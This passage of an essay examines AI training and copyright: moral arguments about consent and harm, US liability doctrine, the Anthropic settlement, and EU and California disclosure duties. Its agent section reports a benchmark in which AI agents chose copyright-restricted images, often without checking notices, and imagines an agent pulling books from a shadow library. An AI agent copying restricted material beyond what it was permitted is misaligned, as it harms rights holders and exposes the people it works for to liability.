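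This explains why many authors feel that developers have misled or used them. It is weaker as proof that developers needed permission, because the lack of a norm allowing a use doesn't mean there is a norm against it. Novelists who published in 1970 didn't expect software to index their books, yet few people think Google Books wronged them for that reason. Privacy norms also protect people from exposure, whereas authors publish to be read. And authors have to put up with some uses they dislike, such as hostile reviews. Inference Magazine's *Bohemians at the Gate* argues that the artist Kawano did not need Mondrian's permission to borrow from him.

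Nissenbaum's theory allows new practices if they serve the purposes of the setting better than the old ones. Defenders of training can say that publishing exists to spread knowledge and encourage new work, and that models do both. Authors can reply that a practice that makes it harder to earn a living from writing will eventually damage the setting it depends on. The theory helps identify the question to argue about but does not settle it.

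*Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent novels, across many genres, have notices on their copyright pages forbidding AI training. A developer that trains on one of these novels cannot claim that its author silently agreed. But the notices probably have no legal force, and printing a refusal does not create a moral right to refuse, just as printing a notice against bad reviews would not create a moral right to forbid them.

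Silence is not good evidence of consent either. McIntyre's second argument compares websites to art galleries, which may ban photography. He suggests that artists can negotiate similar protection from the sites that show their work. Bozenhard objects that few artists have the power to do this. Meta, for example, trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries its users have no practical way to opt out. An illustrator who needs Instagram to find clients has not freely agreed to training just by staying on the site.

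### What creators object to

People often speak for creators in this debate without much evidence of what most of them want. In the UK's consultation, 88% of respondents wanted developers to need a licence in every case, but they had chosen to respond and may not represent creators in general. The notices in novels that forbid AI training are unprompted, but publishers add some of them as a matter of policy, so a notice may reflect the publisher's views more than the novelist's. Penguin Random House, for instance, adopted its own wording in October 2024.

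*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people who work in visual art and design, writing or programming. The interviews covered consent, credit and compensation, which are easy to confuse. A programmer who shares code freely may want only credit, while an illustrator may want the right to refuse the use of their work at any price. Interviews can reveal such differences, but 20 people are too few to show how common each view is.

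Other accounts suggest the objections vary. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) notes that an artist may embrace AI tools and still reject the business models of the companies that make them. One artist it quotes wants a tax on the use of AI art from models trained on artists' work. According to *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), some fan fiction writers have taken their stories off public websites, and others have written sexually explicit stories to spoil the training data. The tax would satisfy someone who wants payment, but probably not a writer who has withdrawn her work.

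### When copying is not speaking

Some theories of copyright favour the developer on moral as well as practical grounds. In *What's Wrong with Copying?*, Drassinower (2015) argues that a work is an act of communication, and that an infringer wrongly appropriates another person's speech. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that someone who publishes a book without permission makes its author speak to the public against his will. On this view, a pirate publisher would wrong Bartz even if its edition increased her sales.

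Someone who copies a book without communicating it to anyone does not commit that wrong. Brauneis, who disagrees, counts Drassinower among the scholars who have defended some version of non-expressive use.

Under this theory, a developer would do no wrong by copying for training if the copies stayed inside the company. Nobody addresses Bartz's words to anyone when software adjusts a model's weights. A new thriller in a similar style is not her speech either, because she did not write it. The developer would wrong Bartz only if the model reproduced her sentences for a user, or perhaps if the company distributed weights from which people could easily recover them.

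Drassinower reaches much the same result as Bracha, but he is concerned with the author's standing as a speaker, whereas Bracha is concerned with whether people gain access to the author's expression. Drassinower's view is therefore especially hard to answer with evidence of lost sales, because a developer could take half of Bartz's readers without making her say anything.

Drassinower's later work, a 2024 essay reviewed in Jotwell, treats lawful copying without permission as part of authorship itself and gives readers a central place. Readers need some freedom to borrow because they may answer an author with works of their own. A critic might argue that software has nothing of its own to say in reply, so perhaps it should not share that freedom. But on Drassinower's theory, a developer that communicates nothing of Bartz's does not need that freedom.

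Drassinower's theory persuasively explains why copying a book in a locked room seems harmless, but it only describes the wrong that copyright should prevent. A company can treat people unfairly without forcing them to speak, so an author who accepts the whole theory could still complain of exploitation.

### Many small losses

A developer can truthfully tell almost any author that leaving out her book would have made no noticeable difference to its model. Derek Parfit's example of the harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows why that may not be a good excuse.

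Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, with each victim wired to a machine. At first, each torturer turns up the current on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns up the current once on all thousand machines. Every victim suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

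Parfit argued that the torturers still act wrongly. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause serious harm, even if nobody could detect the effect of that one act.

Lost book sales can work in the same way. In the invented example of market dilution, 9,000 machine-written titles take 30,000 sales a year from 1,000 human-written ones. If the loss is spread evenly, each machine-written title takes about 0.0033 sales a year from a human author, too few for her to notice, but together they take about 30. Someone who examined each title separately would conclude that nobody had been harmed.

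However, the example does not prove that the authors have been wronged. Torturing people is wrong no matter how few people do it, but competing with them is usually not wrong, and human novelists who took the same 30,000 sales would have wronged nobody. By Parfit's argument, a developer cannot dismiss a harm just because each part of it is tiny. But the argument does not make an ordinary competitive loss unjust, so an author still needs a separate reason to object, such as unfair use of her work.

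*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right for copyright owners over AI training, and bases this on the vast amount of information that AI systems can process. *Dream machine* (2026) similarly stresses that one training run can take in the work of millions of creators, more than any publisher or broadcaster ever used. These arguments explain why it may be worth creating a right that nobody needed when all learners were human. But scale alone doesn't make harmless uses harmful, so the case for the right depends on how training affects authors.

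### One firm and many users

Parfit's torturers raise a puzzle because each can point to the other 999. If a single torturer pressed all thousand buttons, that torturer would clearly be to blame. A developer assembling training data is in the single torturer's position because it chooses the whole collection. It cannot divide that decision into seven million separate ones and call each trivial.

The firm is less clearly in that position when people use the finished model. Thousands of self-publishers may have chosen to write those 9,000 titles, perhaps with models from several companies. They are more like the torturers, and the developers are more like the people who supplied the machines. But a developer can foresee the total effect better than any of its users. It also sets the price, sees how people use the model and can limit some uses. It therefore bears some, though not necessarily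 all, of the moral responsibility for a harm it could have predicted. The fact that a competitor would have sold the same service is no excuse, since every torturer could say something similar.

Bozenhard distinguishes people from machines by their responsibility. Creators bear what he calls inspirational responsibility for how they draw on one another's work. We can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, blame a plagiarist, or ask an imitator to justify herself. A model cannot give reasons or deserve blame in this way, so Bozenhard thinks we may restrict training without restricting human learning.

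The obvious reply is that a company trained the model, and we can ask the company for its reasons. Bozenhard responds to a version of this reply by saying that responsibility may then be spread over too many people. That is sometimes true of responsibility for a model's answers, but a company's managers choose the training data and can explain their choice, so his response is not very convincing there. He also acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out what property right would follow from his argument.

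His point is stronger when it comes to giving credit. A novelist who borrows from Bartz usually knows it and can thank her. Someone who writes a thriller with Claude cannot tell which authors influenced a paragraph, and Anthropic probably cannot tell her either. If most writing came about this way, people could no longer acknowledge their influences, which would be a real loss to authors who care about recognition. That is a reason to develop ways of tracing influence, as the startup Musical AI says it is doing for music, but not an obvious reason to forbid training until someone succeeds.

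### Wrongs to authors, and everything else

Some complaints about AI would remain even if developers had permission for everything they copied. Suppose a studio replaces its illustrators with an image generator trained only on licensed and public-domain pictures. The illustrators lose the same jobs they would have lost to a generator trained on their own work. Their loss may be serious and society may owe them help, but the developer has not wronged them as authors, because it never used anything they made.

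Goetze comes close to admitting this, writing that the unjust distribution of economic opportunities would persist even if artists received royalties for training. If the main complaint were theft, payment and consent should largely resolve it. Since they would not, much of the complaint must be about losing work to machines, a problem artists share with translators and call centre staff.

James Grimmelmann, whom González Salmerón quotes, thinks that complaint belongs outside copyright law, which he says we should not use "as labor policy" to decide what role people will have in an automated world. Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, also objects to using copyright for purposes unrelated to it. The writer Cory Doctorow is, on balance, opposed to AI art, but in *Rewriting copyright law to combat AI won't protect creators* he supports labour law as the better remedy.

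Copyright would also fail to help many of the people Goetze worries about most. Much animation and game art comes from low-paid workers in East Asia, and artists who work for a studio often do not own the copyright in their drawings. If AI developers had to buy licences for those drawings, the studio would receive the money and could spend it on the software that replaces the artists. A union contract that limits the use of image generators, or public support for people who lose their jobs, would help the artists themselves.

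The two sides of Grimmelmann's division, copyright and labour policy, overlap somewhat, because copyright has always been partly about how authors earn a living. US law gives authors exclusive rights so that they can make money from their work and have a reason to produce more. If machine-written books made it impossible to earn anything from a novel, the loss of income would concern copyright as well as labour policy. His argument is therefore more persuasive about studio animators' wages than about a novelist's royalties.

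Concentrated power needs similar treatment. A few companies may come to control the tools with which most people write and draw, but that could happen even if they licensed their training data. Perault and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that restricting training would make AI markets more concentrated. Copyhype denies that paying authors causes concentration and objects to making authors give up their rights as a remedy. Both sides can be partly right, because licence fees may favour rich companies without being the main reason for their power. A government that wants to limit that power can use competition law, which does not depend on whether the companies paid for their books.

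The hardest cases are those in which an author's own work helps to replace her. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* tested models trained further on the complete works of individual authors, and both groups of readers clearly preferred the models' excerpts to those by human writers. A developer that did this with Bartz's novels could not claim that her books made no difference, since a model trained without them might be a much poorer substitute. A talented human could also study all her books and write in her manner, so the training is not wrong merely because the result resembles her work. But the human imitator would have to spend months on every novel, while the developer could sell as many as people wanted to read. Unlike the studio illustrators, Bartz could say both that the company used her work and that this use took readers away from her.

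## Who is liable for automated copying, and what must a developer be able to show?

Nobody can sue a program, so when software copies a novel, a court has to decide which person or company made the copy. US law separates direct infringers, who make copies themselves, from secondary infringers, who are liable for copies that other people make. A direct infringer is liable even if it did not know it was infringing, but to hold a company liable for someone else's copy, the copyright owner has to prove something more, such as intent.

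### Who pressed the button?

In the 1990s Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister who had become a critic, posted writings by the church's founder in an online discussion group. He used a small bulletin board that reached the internet through a company called Netcom. Netcom's computers automatically copied each message, kept it for eleven days and passed it on to other computers. The copyright owners sued Netcom as well as Erlich.

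In Religious Technology Center v. Netcom (1995), Judge Ronald Whyte, a federal trial judge in California, held that Netcom had not directly infringed. Copyright infringement does not require intent, but he thought there should still be "some element of volition or causation". He compared Netcom to a photocopier owner who lets the public use the machine. This became the volitional conduct rule, under which a direct infringer must have caused the copy by its own act. Whyte left open whether Netcom was liable for helping Erlich, because the copyright owners had told Netcom about the postings.

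The Second Circuit applied the rule to Cablevision in 2008, in the same case as the 1.2-second buffer. Cablevision let customers record television programmes on hard disks at its premises, and its system made a separate copy for each customer who chose a programme. The court held that the customer made the copy, just as she would with a video recorder at home. It contrasted asking a copy shop's employee to duplicate a document with giving a command to a machine that obeys automatically. If Cablevision had paid staff to record programmes on request, it would probably have counted as the one making the copies, so whether copying is automated can affect who is liable.

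The choice of content mattered too. Cablevision chose which channels to carry but not the programmes on them. The court thought Cablevision had much more control over its video-on-demand service, for which it picked each film in advance.

Aereo designed its service around the *Cablevision* ruling. It gave each subscriber temporary use of a tiny antenna, made a personal copy of whatever broadcast the subscriber selected, and streamed it to her. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Aereo publicly performed the programmes, because its service closely resembled the cable systems Congress regulated in 1976. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, would have applied the volitional conduct rule and found Aereo not directly liable, because its subscribers chose what to watch. But he thought a service like Netflix could be directly liable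 because it chooses the films it offers.

The *Aereo* majority accepted that a user's role in selecting the content could matter in other cases, and the Ninth Circuit has continued to apply the rule. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), it held that the property website Zillow was not directly liable for photographs its system had posted automatically from estate agents' feeds, but was directly liable for some photographs that its moderators had selected and tagged for a searchable collection.

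### Why the rule gives a developer little help

Netcom and Cablevision won because someone else had asked for the copy. Nobody outside Anthropic asked it to download Library Genesis. Its staff chose the collection, started the download and picked books from it for training. The software copied millions of files on Anthropic's instructions, even though it needed no further input once the download began.

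A developer that crawls the web has a slightly better argument, because it may not know which works its crawler will find. In Parker v. Google (2006), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania held that Google's automatic archiving of Usenet discussions lacked the necessary volition. But the court compared Google to a provider that stores data to serve its users. A developer collects pages for its own product, and decides which sites to crawl and which pages to keep. The more carefully it selects good writing, the harder it is to argue that the copying lacked volition.

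A developer is also unlikely to avoid liability by paying someone else to do the copying. ROSS bought its training memos from LegalEase, which used a subcontractor, Morae Global. Montgomery-Reeves notes in a footnote to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) that ROSS did not dispute on appeal that both firms' acts were attributable to it. The Third Circuit therefore did not have to decide when a developer is responsible for its contractors' acts, and another developer may still contest the point.

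ROSS probably had little to gain by contesting responsibility for LegalEase's memos. Converting the memos to a machine-readable format and then training on them each made new copies of any Westlaw wording they contained. ROSS would have needed a defence for those copies even if LegalEase alone had been responsible for writing the memos.

A developer that buys training data therefore needs to know how the seller made it. In the District of Delaware, Judge Bibas had to compare texts to work out what the memo writers had copied. If the writers had recorded which source they used for each question, ROSS could have discarded the risky memos before training.

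### When a user's prompt produces the copy

The volitional conduct rule helps a developer more when its finished model reproduces a protected text, because the developer can argue that the user who typed the prompt made the copy, just as Cablevision's customers made theirs.

The argument is strong if a user pastes in half of a chapter from *The Lost Night* and asks for the rest, because she chose the book and supplied much of the text. It is weak if a short, innocent request produces lyrics the user did not ask for. In their 2023 complaint against Anthropic, music publishers alleged that a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly produced lyrics from Don McLean's "American Pie". A user who receives those lyrics may not recognise them. The model can produce them because the developer trained it on the song, which makes the service more like video on demand than a video recorder.

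Volition in this sense concerns who caused the copy, so the developer's wishes shouldn't settle the matter, even if the developer can reply that Netflix wants people to watch its films while Anthropic would rather Claude did not recite lyrics. The Munich court took a similar view of responsibility under German law when it held OpenAI liable for lyrics that ChatGPT produced in response to simple queries.

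If the user made the copy, the copyright owner must show that the developer is responsible for the user's infringement. The US Supreme Court made this much harder on 25 March 2026 in Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices alleging that subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox warned and suspended some subscribers but cut off only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the owners $1 billion.

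The Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the decision seems to reject the older standard of "knowledge plus material contribution".

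All nine justices agreed that Cox should win. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected that the majority had no good reason to rule out other theories, such as aiding and abetting. She also thought that internet providers would now have little reason to act against repeat infringers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so a copyright owner would need evidence that the company induced infringement, such as an advertisement promising free copies of bestsellers. It would be easier to hold a company liable for a model built and sold to reproduce one novelist's books, because that model might have no substantial lawful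 use.

*Cox* did not change vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The Fourth Circuit had already rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because the company charged a flat monthly fee whether or not its subscribers infringed. Many chatbot developers also charge a flat fee for subscriptions. But a developer that hosts its own model has far more control than Cox had, because it can filter each answer before the user receives it. If it charges by the amount of text, it also earns a little from every infringing answer, although a copyright owner would still have to persuade a court that this is a direct profit from infringement.

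As a result, a lot now depends on the volitional conduct rule. A developer that made the copy is liable whatever it intended, unless it has a defence such as fair use, but it will usually avoid liability if the user made the copy. Copyright owners therefore have a strong reason to argue that the model's answer is the developer's own copy.

### If an agent gathers the data

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching for and downloading files, with little supervision. A developer might tell one to assemble a million pages of good legal writing and let it choose the sources.

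Existing agents are unreliable at this kind of choice. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) asked agents built on 11 models to pick pictures for websites, merchandise and pitch decks. The agents could choose from 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 similar ones from a commercial picture library. A copyright notice in each file's metadata distinguished the two groups, and a suitable public-domain picture was always available.

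With no instruction about copyright, the agents chose a restricted picture in about 38% to 50% of tasks, and people given comparable tasks did so about 36% of the time. When they were told to respect intellectual property, the rate fell to about 10% to 25% for agents and nearly zero for people. In about 45 of the 100 agent violations the researchers examined, the agent had never opened the metadata. In others, it assumed that any file in the project folder was already cleared, or forgot that it had identified a picture as restricted. Many agents also did worse when the researchers removed the copyright notices.

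The models date from December 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, and the tasks involved choosing pictures for commercial designs rather than collecting training data. But the same errors would matter in a training set, because an agent that skips the notice on one picture in a design task could skip notices on thousands of pages when collecting training data.

A developer that sends an agent to collect data for its own use cannot easily blame the agent, because no outside customer asked for the copies and direct infringement does not require intent. Telling the agent to avoid shadow libraries might still reduce the damages. US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. An infringer that had no reason to know it was infringing may owe as little as $200 per work.

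Responsibility is less clear when a customer uses another company's agent. Suppose a small publisher asks a general-purpose agent to build a dataset of modern thrillers, and the agent takes them from a shadow library without being told to. Neither the publisher nor the company that supplied the agent chose the source, and *Cox* will probably protect the supplier from contributory liability.

*Cablevision* leaves open who is directly liable when an AI agent does the copying. The Second Circuit contrasted a human employee, who decides to operate the copier, with a machine that automatically carries out commands. An agent that chooses where to look and what to copy falls somewhere between the two. Courts could treat it as a photocopier, so that the customer alone makes the copies, or as the supplier's employee, so that the supplier makes them too. The employee comparison seems fairer when the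 supplier controls the agent's access to the web and could have blocked the source, and the photocopier comparison when the customer named the books she wanted.

### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion after Judge Alsup refused to excuse its pirated library. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before fees and costs (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). That is four times the $750 minimum for ordinary infringement.

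By mid-April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites some estimates that participation in class actions averages below 10%. The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.6 million, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Unclaimed money goes to the owners who filed claims, so they could receive roughly $3,100 per claimed work after those fees and about $15 million in administrative costs. Authors often have to share this with their publishers. According to a November update on the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November.

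Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, unless it is legally required to keep them as evidence. In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed works, but kept their claims over anything the models produce and over conduct on or after 25 August 2025. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training, as the authors' lawyers stress in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025).

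The list is much shorter than the seven million or more files Anthropic downloaded. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration. Owners of other works received nothing but remain free to sue.

Anthropic stated in the agreement that none of its commercial models had been trained on either collection. If that is true, it paid $1.5 billion over books it never used to train a product it sold. A developer therefore cannot protect itself just by showing that its released models were not trained on such collections. It also has to account for every collection it acquired and kept.

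The settlement shows how scale can affect the amount owed even when it does not affect liability. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, Anthropic would have owed about $362 million for 482,460 works. At the maximum for wilful infringement, it would have owed more than $72 billion. Some authors objected that $3,000 per work was too little, but Martínez-Olguín thought a verdict of many billions would also have been risky, because courts have questioned whether such large totals are constitutional. A settlement sets no precedent, so the next developer could owe more or less per work.

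### What Europe and California require developers to publish

An author usually can't see a developer's files unless she sues. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act is meant to give her some information earlier. As Kochetkov explains, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect reservations of rights. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training.

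Both duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act exempts many open-source models from some other paperwork but not from these two duties.

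Developers use the Commission's template for the summary to name large public datasets, describe data they licensed or collected from users, and list the main websites they scraped. They must normally list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content scraped from each.

A newspaper may find its website on such a list, but a novelist whose book reached the developer through a pirated collection may learn only that the developer used a collection of books. Kochetkov points out that the summary is the only routine source of information for owners who want to know whether a developer respected their reservations. He argues that the duty serves regulators better than it serves the people who would act on the information. He analysed 40 legal and policy documents and found no general duty for developers to acknowledge authors whose works they use for training.

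Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. The law covers systems offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The summary must include the data's sources or owners, when the developer collected the data and how they cleaned it. Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed any datasets and whether the data include copyrighted works. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair competition.

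The question about copyright is of limited use to authors. Almost every large collection of modern text contains copyrighted works, so a developer can truthfully answer yes without disclosing whether it used a particular book, such as Andrea Bartz's *The Lost Night*. Neither law requires developers to list individual works.

### The records for one novel

Suppose a developer has two digital copies of *The Lost Night*, one scanned from a second-hand paperback and the other from Books3. After cleaning, the two texts may be identical, so reading them would not show that the developer acquired only the scan lawfully. Software that removes duplicates might delete the scan, leaving the developer to train on the pirated copy of a book it owns.

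To prevent this, the developer has to record where each file came from when it arrives, and keep that record attached to the text through every later stage. The rulings and statutes suggest the following records:

| Stage | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Source, date and means of access, including any login or payment | *Bartz* treated bought and pirated books differently; the EU, Singapore and the UK require lawful access |
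| Collection | Licence terms, or any reservation in force on that date | Article 4 of the EU copyright directive and Article 53 of the AI Act |
| Selection | Purpose of the copy, and why the developer needed this kind of work | *Warhol* requires a separate defence for each use; ROSS lost partly because it copied for ease |
| Storage | Who could open the file, what they did with it and when they deleted it | Anthropic's permanent library needed its own defence; Article 4 limits how long copies may be kept |
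| Cleaning and training | Duplicates and works removed, and which training runs used each source | Repetition increases memorisation; a court may order a developer to undo the use of a work |
| Before release | Works tested for memorisation, the method and the results | The Munich court held that memorised lyrics in a model's weights infringe |
| After release | Complaints, and what the developer did about them | Ignoring a complaint may be evidence that later infringement was wilful |

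In Europe, a case can depend on when the owner reserved its rights. If a crawler copied a site on 20 February and the owner reserved its rights on 1 March, the copy may be lawful. The site will show only the current versions of its robots.txt file and terms of use, so without dated copies of both, the developer may be unable to prove that the copying came first. Kneschke's case suggests that the developer should also record what its crawler could read at the time, since the Hamburg appeal court asked whether software in 2021 could recognise a reservation written in ordinary prose.

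The results of a memorisation test depend on the prompts. Cooper and colleagues extracted far more of *Beloved* when they used longer openings, so a developer that records a low score without the method has shown little. The developer should also test again when researchers publish a better technique.

Under *Cox*, a developer does not become contributorily liable just by continuing to serve users after a copyright owner complains. But an ignored complaint could still help raise the damages if a court finds that the developer itself made the copies. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also commit to naming a contact for copyright complaints.

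Candid records can hurt the company that keeps them. In *Bartz* and *ROSS*, evidence that the companies had copied to save trouble helped the other side. But writing less down is also risky, because a developer that relies on fair use has to prove it, and a company that destroys relevant records when it expects a lawsuit may be penalized. It is safer to decide why a collection is needed and whether it is lawful before copying it than to leave the reasons out of the file.

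### What this costs a small developer

Storing the records is cheap. At a kilobyte per file, the history of two million articles would take up about two gigabytes. Most of the expense comes from finding out what to record, because someone has to read licences, trace datasets that other people compiled and decide what to do about unclear sources. Reconstructing those facts after training costs much more than recording them at the start, and may be impossible if a website has changed or a seller has closed.

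Testing one model on 10,000 books would also cost about $60,000, assuming the three hours of processor time per book that Cooper and colleagues needed and a price of $2 an hour. That is a tiny expense for a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but a start-up might be able to afford to test only the works its model is most likely to have memorised, such as famous books and texts that appear many times in its training data.

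The EU makes some allowance for company size. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% of the domains they scraped, or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. This spares most start-ups from having to reconstruct the training data of a model they downloaded, which they would be unable to do.

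Publication carries risks that are no smaller for small companies. A list of sources can show competitors how a developer built a good dataset. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013, arguing among other things that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. A list also helps copyright owners decide whom to sue, and a small company may be unable to pay for a defence even if its copying was lawful. If only honest developers publish useful summaries, they may attract lawsuits that less open competitors avoid.

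A reasonable compromise would be to require every developer to keep detailed records but let small ones publish only a short summary. A regulator or court could then inspect the full records when an owner has specific grounds for suspicion. This would protect most trade secrets and keep routine costs down. But an individual author would still have trouble finding those grounds, because the short summary might not mention her book. A search tool would help her more than a longer public summary if it let her enter a title and learn whether the developer had used it, without revealing the rest of the collection. The *Bartz* settlement website already offers a similar search for the 482,460 works on its list.
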